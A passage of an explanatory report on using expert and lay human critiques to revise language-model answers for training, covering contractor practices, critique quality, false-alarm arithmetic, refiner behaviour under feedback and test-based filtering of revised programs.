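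AI companies have been hiring more specialists. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Scale, a data supplier that began with basic labelling, had gradually taken on better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees. OpenAI was by then relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which focuses on finding experts. OpenAI has also collected specialists' own work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that it and its supplier Handshake AI asked people in various occupations for real documents, spreadsheets and code, along with the request behind each one. Such files give a model examples of good work, but no critiques of its own answers.

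Critiques can cost much less than expert writing. Ling and colleagues paid each finance professional $15 for ten questions, which took 20 to 30 minutes. That is $30 to $45 an hour, or $1.50 per critique. They estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write one brief from scratch, which at the same rates would cost $60 to $180.

The low price also affected the critiques. For each of 520 questions, several professionals compared three AI-written answers, chose the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. The suggested improvements averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or no longer than five words. In the pilot round, the most common requests were for better section headings and for summaries or tables. Many of these critiques are shallow, even though professionals wrote them. Ling and colleagues suggest that the side-by-side layout may have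 drawn attention to appearance and discouraged close reading. The critics also had less than five minutes per question.

One question was about the average profit margin of T-Mobile US over five years. All nine critics chose the answer with a table. Ling and colleagues print two of the critiques, one by a vice-president for IT and one by a business development manager. The two critics ask for the newest year first, a chart, and figures for 2025, but neither says whether the margins in the table are correct.

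A language model then revised the answers, and 100 other professionals rated the originals and revisions without knowing which was which. For the 50 questions tested, the average rating rose from 6.87 out of 10 to 7.33. But when the model worked from the critics' votes alone, the average was 7.29, so the written critiques added no measurable benefit overall. Still, the revisions based on written critiques were rated highest for 22 questions, those based on votes alone for 10, and the originals for 18.

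Revision also lowered the scores of the best answers, those originally rated 9 or 10, by an average of 2.2 points. Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to unnecessary restructuring, but some of it may be statistical, because an answer that got a lucky high rating will tend to score higher than its revisions. Still, a developer could reasonably leave strong answers alone unless a critic identifies a specific error. The raters judged quality as readers and did not check the facts systematically. Ling and colleagues describe their critics as semi-experts and advise against relying on the method for exact facts or figures without further checks.

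### When the expert has a chatbot do the work

Hiring a specialist doesn't ensure that the specialist writes the critique. In September 2026, Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors were rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies to real users (*Inside ‘Project Lily’*). A week later, Cox reported that suppliers had dismissed several of OpenAI's contractors for using AI to do their work (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

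Three people working on OpenAI projects told Cox that the rules forbade AI, and two of them knew of dismissals. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, told him that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes any expert it catches using one. These accounts establish that some contractors use AI despite the rules, but not how common this is.

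When a specialist copies a critique from a chatbot, it appears under the specialist's name but misses whatever the chatbot missed. If several critics use the same chatbot, their apparently independent critiques may amount to a single opinion, with the same mistakes in each. If the chatbot is closely related to the model in training, it may also overlook the kinds of error that model tends to make. Working openly with a model, as OpenAI's contractors did when they edited CriticGPT's drafts, is different because the team knows which parts came from the model.

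Hidden AI use is hard to detect. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work rather than use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. Common warning signs are repeated words, distinctive punctuation and very fast completion. All are indirect, since an expert may also work fast. Asking the critic to explain one diagnosis in a short conversation would test the relevant knowledge more directly.

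Some workers don't try. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they had chosen between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Working conditions may contribute. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, lists low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems data workers face in the United States.

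### Splitting the task or allowing a skip

In December 2024, Google restricted when its raters could skip tasks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. TechCrunch had seen internal guidance for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors rate answers from Gemini models. Under the old rule, contractors were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, in coding or mathematics for example. The new rule was, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or if it involved harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better.

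Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new rule need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were judging only what they understood. By Google's account, the case doesn't show lay errors passing directly into training, but wrong measurements can still mislead the people who decide what to fix.

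The defence of partial ratings also depends on raters knowing what they don't understand. The complex-number program gives reason to doubt that they do. Even when raters accurately note what they couldn't judge, the note is useful only if somebody acts on it. If an answer about a drug is well organised but gives the wrong dose, a lay critic can honestly praise the organisation and admit knowing nothing about doses. Unless an expert then checks the dose, the developer is left with a favourable review of a dangerous answer.

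The practice continued in 2025. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, citing an investigation by The Guardian, reports that raters with no special expertise were checking answers on architecture, astrophysics and medical guidance. The Guardian's article, reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater who had ten minutes for each task and dozens of tasks a day. GlobalLogic has dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. Deccan Herald reports that they had advanced degrees and experience in teaching, writing or research, and that tools to rate chatbot answers automatically were in development.

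Letting critics skip tasks isn't enough by itself, and OpenAI's code reviewers seldom skipped any. Critics paid only for completed tasks have a reason to attempt everything. Developers can reduce this pressure by also paying for the time spent reading and declining tasks. They can also record skips by subject, since a near-zero skip rate in a mixed queue is a warning sign that critics are guessing. Skipped tasks should go to a named expert or stay out of training. Leaving them out reduces the data in the hardest subjects, but it avoids training the model on false critiques.

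Splitting the critique between a lay critic and an expert can save expert time when parts of an answer can be checked separately. The lay critic can check that the cited works exist, the sums add up and the answer follows the user's instructions, while the expert judges the technical claims. The expert should see the final version, because shortening an answer at a lay critic's request may remove something essential.

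Other tasks are harder to divide. Rosenthal and colleagues found that a conversation lost its flow when several people shared the writing, so they divided the work by stage. They recommend that the larger outside group write the conversations and the in-house group review them. The in-house annotators took 30 to 45 minutes to review a conversation and 60 to 75 minutes to write one.

### Helping lay critics do better

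Expert knowledge can also reach a lay critic through a rubric, a list of points to consider. *Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and Krause, 2016) compared the comments student designers received on a visual design from experts and from novices recruited online. Some critics in each group used a rubric written by experts, and the rest had none. Feedback from novices who used the rubric was rated just as valuable as feedback from experts.

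The result is encouraging, but *Almost an Expert* measured how valuable students found the critiques, and students may value a clear, confident comment whether or not it is correct. Visual design also suits novice critics because, as with student essays, the audience's reaction is part of what matters.

A technical rubric has to name the faults to look for. For the file-opening program that confused `/safedir` with `/safedir2`, it might include the instruction "Check whether the program would accept a folder whose name merely begins with the permitted name." A careful lay programmer could follow that instruction, but someone with security experience would have to foresee the problem and write it down. *Critique style guide*, by Krause, Garncarz and colleagues, notes that rubrics require experts to write them and may not transfer even between areas of design. Writing a rubric is therefore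 more worthwhile for a thousand similar programs than for a thousand unrelated questions.

Feedback lets critics improve as the work goes on. In a pilot round, both groups of annotators that Rosenthal and colleagues studied wrote conversations that were too easy for the AI assistant. The in-house annotators needed to correct the assistant in 1.5 of 3.7 exchanges on average, and the outside annotators in 1.1 of 4.0. The researchers then gave feedback, added worked examples and built reminders into the software. By the next round, both groups had learned to ask harder questions and repair more of the answers. The in-house average rose to 7.0 of 7.6 exchanges, and the outside average to 3.0 of 4.2.

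At the final review, reviewers accepted 87% of the in-house group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's. The difference can't be confidently attributed to the in-house group's direct contact with the researchers, because the in-house annotators were also more experienced, had a different pay scheme and did the reviewing themselves. They also accepted 72% of a set of conversations written by a language model, although these drew on a much narrower range of documents. The annotation company had already rejected 309 of the outside group's 800 conversations, so that group's acceptance rate would probably have been below 69% without this screening.

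The study's outside annotators never commented on the training materials, but their early mistakes matched problems that the in-house group had already raised. The researchers used the in-house group's questions to improve the materials for everyone. A developer who can speak to only a few critics can likewise use their questions to improve the instructions for the rest.

### Adding more critics

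If no expert is available, a developer may assign several lay critics to each answer. Suppose three critics each catch 30% of errors, independently of one another. An error escapes all three with probability 0.7³, so together they catch

$$1-0.7^3 = 0.657,$$

or about 66%. But if the three share a gap in their knowledge, they catch none of the errors in it, and thirty such critics would do no better.

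A real pool of critics probably falls somewhere in between. Suppose all the critics miss the same half of the errors, and each independently catches 60% of the rest. Each critic then catches 30% overall, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish this pool from the independent one. But three of them together catch only 47% of errors, and ten catch just under 50%, whereas ten fully independent critics would catch 97%.

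False alarms also accumulate. If each of three critics independently reports a nonexistent fault in 20% of correct answers, at least one of them will do so in 49% of correct answers. If the developer keeps only the faults that two or more critics name, false alarms will remain in at most 10% of correct answers, but the share of real faults that the independent critics catch together will fall from 66% to 22%, which is less than one critic catches alone.

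Before hiring more critics, it is worth checking how much the current ones overlap. The developer can give them all the same answers with known faults and see which faults are still missed as each critic's list is added. If the fourth and fifth critics find almost nothing new while known faults remain, the critics probably all miss the same kinds of fault, and the next hire should have a different background.

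## What a wrong critique does to the revised answer

Some wrong critiques will reach the refiner no matter how carefully a developer matches critics to tasks. Their effect depends on whether the refiner follows them, ignores them or follows them in part. The table shows how each response can turn out for the summing program. The valid critique is about the original program, and the false alarm is about the repaired one, which already removes zero and the negative numbers. Each cell gives the refiner's change and the program's resulting output for list B, which should be 21.

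| Refiner's response | Valid critique: "Remove zero and the negatives first" | False alarm: "`lst[:3]` takes four numbers. Use `lst[:2]`" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | Removes both: 21, right | Takes only two numbers: 11, wrong |
| Ignores | Changes nothing: −4, wrong | Changes nothing: 21, right |
| Half-follows | Removes the negatives but keeps zero: 11, wrong | Writes `lst[0:3]`, which means the same as before: 21, right |

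Following a critique helps when the critic is right and hurts when the critic is wrong. The effect of following only part of it is less predictable. Here, the refiner loses the benefit of the valid critique and avoids the harm of the false one, but a refiner could also believe the false claim that the repaired program is faulty, distrust the proposed fix and break a different line.

When a critique correctly says that an answer is faulty but misidentifies the fault, the refiner may do best to accept the verdict and look for the real fault on its own. Following the whole critique usually leaves that fault in place, as does ignoring it. Searching independently gives the refiner a chance of finding the fault, which depends on how well it can locate an error when told only that one exists.

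### Telling a model that it is wrong

A chemistry experiment suggests the chance can be poor. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Resonance-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They then sent it a second message about each answer, worded the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

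The model learned first from explanations written by a larger model, then from its own correct answers, and finally from pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. Its accuracy on 5,000 test reactions was 31% after the first stage, 39% after the second, and 43% after the third. The table gives results for the three stages in order, averaged over eight tries per reaction.

| Second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers rescued |
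|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review the answer and keep or change it | 5.7, 3.2, 3.6% | 1.3, 1.1, 1.8% |
| There may be an issue with the answer | 10.6, 7.8, 11.7% | 2.8, 2.9, 3.9% |
| An evaluator marked the answer as incorrect | 26.6, 19.9, 30.1% | 5.2, 5.6, 5.8% |
| The answer is incorrect | 31.0, 21.5, 32.3% | 6.3, 6.0, 6.4% |
| None; the model answers the question afresh | 41.8, 28.0, 25.1% | 17.2, 17.7, 17.4% |

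When told that it was wrong, the model gave up between 22% and 32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. At the final stage, this meant losing about 134 right answers and gaining 37 for every 1,000 reactions. A neutral request for a second look did little harm. By the final stage, a fresh attempt with no feedback lost fewer right answers than telling the model it was wrong, and corrected almost three times as many wrong ones.

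A script sent these messages, which gave a verdict without identifying an error. A person who wrongly reports an error gives a reason, which could make the critique more persuasive or easier to refute. Aneesh and colleagues also trained a larger model that reached about 79% accuracy, but they tested responses to feedback only on the small one. Still, the experiment shows that a false verdict alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

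Softer wording in the critique reduced the harm more than the benefit. At the final stage, the model lost about 3.6 right answers for every wrong one it corrected when told flatly that it was wrong, and about 2.1 when told there might be an issue. A critic who is unsure should therefore say so, at least if the refiner behaves like this model.

### Human critiques of failing programs

People do sometimes express doubt. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared human critiques with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model and now long out of date. For each of 20 programming puzzles, 14 of them introductory, they used two GPT-4 programs that had failed their unit tests.

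Fifteen graduate students and one machine-learning engineer explained what was wrong with the 40 programs. Each participant received five programs suited to their experience, along with the error message and two explanations by GPT-4. They could use the explanations, run code and search online. Two people critiqued each program, producing 80 human critiques, which the team compared with 80 of GPT-4's. GPT-4 then wrote 25 revised programs from each critique, and the unit tests determined which worked.

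GPT-4's revisions passed 33.3% of the time when they followed its own critiques and 52.6% of the time when they followed human critiques. The relative gain was larger on harder puzzles. The pass rate rose from 19.3% to 45.7% on interview-level puzzles and from 3.7% to 14.7% on programming-competition puzzles, although each of these groups contained only three puzzles. Very few of the human critiques included code that GPT-4 could have copied.

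Olausson and colleagues read all 160 critiques quickly and marked the obviously inaccurate ones, finding 7 among the 80 human critiques and 32 among GPT-4's 80. Both counts are probably too low, since a quick reading would miss subtler mistakes. The participants expressed uncertainty in seven critiques, and GPT-4 never did. The team thinks human critiques led to better repairs because they were more accurate, more willing to suggest large changes and able to express doubt, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

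One of the human mistakes shows that a critic can find the fault and still recommend a fix that breaks the program. The puzzle asks how to split a pile of cards between two players so that their totals are as close as possible, with at least one card each. The faulty program also allowed splits that gave one player all the cards. A participant noticed this, but recommended starting the search for the smallest difference at negative infinity. No difference is smaller than that, so the program would always return negative infinity. The starting value should have been positive infinity. A refiner that used the diagnosis but rejected the fix would do better here than one that followed the whole critique.

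One of GPT-4's mistakes was less harmful. A program was supposed to name the candidate with the most votes, but it required the winner to have more than half the votes. GPT-4 recommended accepting exactly half as well. In the test case, the leading candidate had 4 of 11 votes, so the program would still have failed in the same way.

Whether a repair works can depend on the critic. For one introductory program, all 25 revisions based on one participant's critique passed, and none of those based on the other participant's did. The critic also mattered in a companion experiment with model critics. Code Llama, a small open model, succeeded in 9% of its repairs to one set of Python problems when it used its own critiques, 20% with critiques from the stronger GPT-3.5, and 39% with GPT-4's.

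The experiment compared capable programmers with a model and had no lay group, so it can't show how much worse a lay person's critiques would have been. Every program was also known to be faulty, so the participants never had to decide whether anything was wrong, and no false alarm could break a working program.

### Critiques that miss the real fault

A wrong diagnosis did no further damage in the vote-counting example, but it may in other cases. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to solve physics problems, with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as critic. GPT-4o compared each solution with the correct one, identified the first wrong step, and classified the error as a misread problem, a misapplied principle or a miscalculation. Each type of error called for a different kind of feedback. The small model used that feedback to revise its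 solution and learned from the result.

Accuracy improved in almost every comparison, but some kinds of error became more common. On one set of problems, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the four models, misapplied a principle in 39% of its wrong answers before training and 66% afterwards. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that feedback may introduce new errors into the revision if it doesn't address the real fault.

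If the reported shares hold for all wrong answers, errors from misapplied principles rose from about 27% to 33% of all problems after training, which suggests a real increase. Part of the growth in their share of wrong answers could still reflect the disappearance of other errors, since the trained model answered 50% of the problems correctly, up from 31%.

New errors from misdirected feedback are a plausible explanation of the pattern, but the experiment did not show that they caused it. Jaiswal and colleagues measured errors in the finished models when they worked without feedback, and did not record how accuracy changed between the first and revised solutions. They also did not test the three kinds of feedback separately.

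A refiner may also fail to act on a correct verdict because its input includes the old answer. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied what happens when a small model's attempt to use a software tool fails. The usual practice is to add the failed command and the error message to the conversation, then let the model try again. Gumaan measured how likely six models were to write the same command before and after this record appeared. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

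To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. Most of the effect remained. The text of the command accounted for 83% of it, because language models tend to repeat text in their input. More detailed error messages and an instruction not to repeat failed commands made almost no difference. Replacing the command with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

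The same thing happened when the models had to repair faulty programs, a task close to a refiner's. Error messages that quoted the failed command made repetition slightly more likely. A critique that quotes a faulty line might do the same, though Gumaan did not test critiques. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger one repeated itself less. A developer using a much larger refiner should therefore test for the problem before changing how the refiner receives the old answer.

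### Refiners that resist good advice

Larger models can also fail to act on feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model wrote feedback. This critic had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, but was not allowed to reveal the answer.

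With the feedback, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, 27 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But all five models levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated they could reach by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best ended 15 to 25% short. Most of the remaining failures occurred despite clear and accurate feedback. Forcing the models to vary their answers more narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained the gap.

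On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to one or two options that the critic had already rejected. Gumaan found similar repetition. The models may have copied their earlier answers, which were still in the input, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

Other evidence suggests that models can use specific instructions well. *RefineBench* (2025) tested 34 models on improving their own answers, with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by only 0.8% over five rounds when it had to find the faults itself. Models did substantially better when told what to fix. This is consistent with *Feedback Friction*, which also found that good feedback helps but, unlike *RefineBench*, compared the improvement with an estimated maximum.

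Jiang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether a refiner that resists good critiques also resists bad ones, because it gave feedback only on wrong answers. A model could never lose a right answer by revising, so resisting feedback could only hurt its results.

Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, tested misleading feedback, though of a different kind. Their system revises an AI assistant's standing instructions instead of individual answers. One model comments on each turn in a batch of conversations, and another uses the comments to rewrite the instructions. The system also receives an outside evaluation of how the conversations went. Lin and colleagues reversed 20, 40 or 60% of these evaluations.

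Performance stayed close to normal with up to 40% of the evaluations reversed, and fell at 60%, when most were wrong. But the turn-by-turn comments did not depend on the evaluations, so their quality did not change. The result suggests that sound written comments can compensate for many wrong evaluations. It is little evidence of what happens when the comments themselves are wrong, as those from lay critics would be. A closer test would corrupt the written feedback, as researchers did when training models with a method called MulFeRL.

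The reversed evaluations were also spread over many conversations, and each rewrite drew on ten of them, so errors could partly cancel out. When a refiner revises one answer in response to one critique, there are no other critiques to offset an error.

### When refinement does more good than harm

A developer can weigh these effects with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the share of answers that are already right. Let *s* be critique recall, here the chance that the critic names the real fault in a wrong answer, and *r* the chance that such a critique leads to a correct revision. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the critic reports a fault in a right answer, and *h* the chance that such a report leads to a wrong revision.

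Of all answers, a share 1 − *p* are wrong, and refinement repairs a fraction *sr* of these. A share *p* are right, and refinement spoils a fraction *fh* of these. The change in the share of right answers is therefore

$$\Delta = (1-p)sr - pfh.$$

Refinement helps only if this is positive, which means that the false-alarm rate must satisfy

$$f < \frac{(1-p)sr}{ph}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.3. If 60% of answers are initially correct, refinement helps if the critic raises false alarms on fewer than 67% of correct answers. If 90% are initially correct, the limit falls to 11%. The table shows results for 1,000 answers when the critic raises false alarms on 20% of the correct ones.

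| Answers right at first | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 67% | 120 | 36 | +84 |
| 800 | 25% | 60 | 48 | +12 |
| 900 | 11% | 30 | 54 | −24 |
| 950 | 5% | 15 | 57 | −42 |

The critic behaves the same way in every row. A pool of critics that improved an early model can therefore start to harm a later one, even if the critics haven't changed. As the model's answers improve, critics must raise fewer false alarms to avoid doing more harm than good.

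Equivalently, if each critique counts as one claim, refinement helps only if the critic's precision exceeds *h*/(*r* + *h*), which is one third with these illustrative values. This threshold doesn't depend on how many answers are right, but the critic's precision does. The precision of the critic in the table falls from 63% when 60% of answers are right to 22% when 90% are, because there are fewer real faults to find and more right answers to misjudge. Precision measured on an old model's answers is therefore a poor guide to precision on a new model's.

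Telling Resonance-8B that it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points after the first stage of training and by 9.2 after the last, compared with the neutral request. Most of the increase came from the model's higher starting accuracy, which left it with more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The model changed nearly the same fraction of its right answers to wrong ones at both stages. If it had revised right and wrong answers at the same rates as after the first stage, its higher starting accuracy alone would have raised the loss to 7.6 points. Aneesh and colleagues instead treat the increase as growing sensitivity to negative feedback.

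Several other works use the same accounting. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to correct wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) identifies a hard limit when accuracy is already high. If 95% of answers are right, a process that spoils more than one in 19 of those right answers lowers accuracy overall, even if it corrects every wrong one.

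*The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives a reason to think an *h* of 0.3 may be optimistic. On a multiple-choice question, a refiner that changes its answer at random will sometimes return to the right option. An open-ended task has so many possible wrong answers that nearly every revision prompted by a false alarm may spoil a correct one. If *h* is 1 and the other illustrative values stay the same, the tolerable false-alarm rate falls from 67% to 20% when 60% of answers are right, and from 11% to about 3% when 90% are.

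Many expert-level answers are neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) deals with this by counting the separate facts that a complete answer must state correctly. Revision recovers some of the missing facts and damages some of the correct ones. It is worthwhile when the share of facts missing is at least

$$\frac{\text{damage rate}}{\text{recovery rate}+\text{damage rate}}.$$

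If revision recovers 30% of missing facts and damages 6% of correct ones, it adds more correct facts than it damages only when an answer lacks more than a sixth of the facts it needs. This could help explain why revision lowered the scores of the best business briefs in the study by Ling and colleagues, though that study measured readers' ratings rather than facts.

### What measured rates look like

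Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) measured these rates for an automatic critic in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. The critic checked language models' statements against chemical databases and, when it found an error, gave the model the correct value. For molecular formulas, it caught 82% of errors, and the model repaired 97% of those. The error rate fell from 22% to 4%, close to the 4.5% that the calculation predicts.

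Repair rates were high for every kind of fact studied, between 80 and 97%. Recall varied far more, from 19 to 94%, so errors were harder to find than to repair. Human critics rarely have the correct value to provide, and repair can be much less successful without it, as with the chemistry model, whose rescue rate was about 6%.

Polat and colleagues also tried to raise recall for formation energies (the energy a compound takes up or releases as it forms) by adding a second detector, which flagged a value when the model gave different ones on repeated attempts. Recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but the answers got no better and may have got worse. The detector flagged nearly everything, including 94% of the correct values from Claude Sonnet 5, and it supplied no correct value to use instead. A lay critic who objects to anything unfamiliar would also have high recall.

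Another of their results shows how a critic can be consistently wrong. The team checked the models' figures for band gaps, which determine how a material conducts electricity, against a database. The critic reported 116 errors, but the models were right in 107 of those cases. The database values came from a type of calculation that gives lower figures than laboratory measurement, and the models had given the laboratory figures. A specialist would know that the two differ. A lay critic who looked up each value in the same database would wrongly report the same 107 errors, and a refiner that relied on the database would replace correct figures with incorrect ones.

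### Whether resistance helps

Making the refiner less likely to act on all critiques, valid or not, doesn't change the tolerable false-alarm rate if the reduction is the same for both. If the refiner becomes half as likely to act on any critique, both *r* and *h* fall by half, so refinement repairs half as many answers and spoils half as many. This halves both the damage from a bad pool of critics and the benefit of a good one, but under the break-even rule it can't make a harmful process helpful. Resistance can do that only if the refiner rejects false critiques more often than valid ones.

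To be selective, the refiner needs knowledge that the critic lacks. *Correction and Corruption* reports an experiment in which one model solved 500 problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. The solutions are advice from a model rather than critiques by people, but the experiment includes both right and wrong first answers. Alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of the problems and Mistral solved 34.6%. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but made 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers, made only 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, and reached 85.2%.

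Llama was partly selective, since copying Mistral throughout would have left it with an accuracy of roughly 35%, but it would have done better to ignore the advice. Mistral would have lost most of the benefit of the advice it received by resisting it. A weak refiner working from expert critiques is in Mistral's position. A strong refiner working from lay critiques is in Llama's, and more developers will face this case as models improve and the critics stay the same.

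None of these experiments gave one refiner both valid and false critiques written by people and recorded how often it followed each kind. A developer can run that test on a small scale. The sample has to include answers that are already right, because a developer who revises only wrong ones, as Olausson and Jiang did, can't measure *h*. It would also help to compare an instruction to fix the fault with one that lets the refiner keep the original answer. With the second kind of instruction, Resonance-8B made far fewer right answers wrong, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones.

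The break-even rule assumes the developer keeps every revision. If a reliable checker can reject revisions that made answers worse and restore the originals, false alarms mostly waste effort, and even an imprecise critic can be useful.

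## From revised answers to a trained model when answers can be checked

When a checker rejects a bad revision, the developer loses a training example instead of adding a false one. But checkers make mistakes too, and some newer methods let a critique influence the model in ways that no checker tests.

### Imitation learning from language feedback, step by step

The process that Chen and colleagues built in 2023 depends heavily on a checker. They used CodeGen-Mono, a small open model that today's models far surpass, and 974 Python exercises for beginners. Each exercise has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests. The team put one of the tests in the description to make the expected input and output clear. The process had five steps:

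1. The model wrote 30 programs for each exercise. For 321 exercises, all 30 failed.
2. Annotators looked at up to ten failing programs for each of these exercises, chose one that seemed easy to correct, and wrote a critique of it. They also repaired the program themselves with as few edits as possible. The team kept 195 programs, each with its critique and repair.
3. The team trained a copy of CodeGen-Mono as the refiner, using 44 of these programs.
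4. The refiner used the human critiques to write 30 revisions of each of another 128 programs. For 78 programs, at least one revision passed the tests.
5. The team picked one passing revision at random for each of the 78 programs and trained the original model to write it from the exercise description alone.

These 78 examples raised the share of programs that passed on the first attempt from 26% to 36% on 100 other exercises.

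### Why tests stop many bad critiques

The process starts from programs that have already failed, so in terms of the break-even rule, a false alarm has no right answers to spoil. Shallow critiques also do little harm, because a program still fails the same test if the refiner only renames a variable or adds a comment. A wrong diagnosis usually leaves the real fault in place, so the tests reject that revision too.

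Before training the refiner, Chen and colleagues tested whether critiques affected CodeGen-Mono's repairs by shuffling them, so that each program came with a critique of a different one. This is close to giving the model wrong critiques. The model repaired 13.8% of programs within ten attempts with the right critiques and 4.0% with unrelated ones. A developer who filters repairs with tests would mainly end up with fewer training examples, because the failed repairs never enter the training set.

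The test has two limits. A lay critic's mistake concerns the program at hand, so it may be more persuasive than a critique of a different program, which is easy to recognise as irrelevant. The team also didn't report results for repairs made without any critique, so the 4.0% doesn't show whether an unrelated critique is worse than none.

Chen and colleagues kept only critiques they had verified as correct, and they also required the annotator's own repair to pass the tests and change less than about half of the program. The experiment therefore shows that critiques can improve a model after both researchers and tests have screened them, but not how well the tests would have worked on unscreened critiques from lay critics. Screening also makes mistakes more expensive, since each annotated program took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

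A revision can pass even when the critique behind it was wrong. When InstructGPT served as both critic and refiner, its revisions were often correct even when its critiques were not. This does no harm if the developer trains only on the revision, but methods that also train on the critique can train the model on a wrong one.

### What still gets through

Three tests can't cover everything a program should do, and here the refiner could see only one of them. A partial repair, such as the summing program that ignores the sign, may pass the tests, and tests of the file-opening program would not reveal the problem with `/safedir2` unless their author had thought of it. So whoever writes the tests must supply the knowledge that a lay critic lacks.

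A short calculation shows how much the quality of the filter matters. Let *w* be the share of refinements that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong refinements that pass the filter, and *b* the share of right ones that pass. The wrong share of the training set is then

$$\frac{wa}{wa+(1-w)b}.$$

Suppose that 30% of refinements are wrong and the filter passes 95% of the right ones. If it passes 20% of the wrong ones, about 8% of the training set is wrong. If it passes 80% of the wrong ones, about 27% of the training set is wrong, which is hardly better than the 30% with no filter. The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher error rates among the refinements.

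| Refinements that are wrong | Training set wrong if 20% of wrong ones pass | Training set wrong if 80% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 30% | 8% | 27% |
| 60% | 24% | 56% |
| 90% | 65% | 88% |

Even a fairly strict filter can't make up for very poor refinements, and in difficult subjects most revisions may fail. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, only 19% of individual revisions passed. If, for illustration, their tests passed 95% of right programs and 5% of wrong ones, about 22% of the passing programs would have been wrong. The true figure is unknown because the team used unit tests both to filter the training programs and to score the final model, so a fault that the tests can't detect would be missed at both stages.

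Repeated attempts make leaks more likely. Imagine a critique so misleading that the refiner never writes a correct program from it, although each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. Over 30 attempts, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is

$$1-0.98^{30}=0.45,$$

or 45%. With no correct revision to compete with it, that program becomes the training example. A developer who allows many attempts therefore needs stricter tests than one who allows a single attempt.

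Filtering also changes which problems the model learns from. The annotators chose programs that looked easy to correct and skipped an exercise if every program needed extensive work. The refiner succeeded less often when a critique addressed several faults, so both steps favour programs with one small fault. Poor critics would skew the selection further. Suppose a developer starts with 500 failing programs in basic Python and 500 in cryptography, and the critics' comments lead to a passing revision for 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. Cryptography then supplies only 50 of the 350 training examples, although the model failed equally often in both subjects.

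The yield of passing revisions is therefore worth recording by subject. A low yield may reflect poor critiques or hard problems. The developer can tell these apart by running the refiner on the same programs without critiques. If it does just as well, the critiques are adding nothing.

### Human critics and InstructGPT

Chen and colleagues also trained CodeGen-Mono on other material for the same exercises. The table shows how often the resulting models succeeded in one attempt and within ten.

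| Training material | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Refinements based on human critiques | 36% | 68% |
| The annotators' own repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and refinements, with one worked example in its instructions | 19% | 55% |
| The same, with two worked examples | 25% | 59% |

The InstructGPT results look like evidence that poor critiques can undo the benefit of training. In a sample of 50 critiques from each source, InstructGPT's critiques addressed an average of 1.1 faults, while the human critiques addressed 1.8. InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% of the failing programs, and another 8% of its critiques were unrelated to the program. None of the human critiques in the sample had either problem, though the team had already removed incorrect ones.

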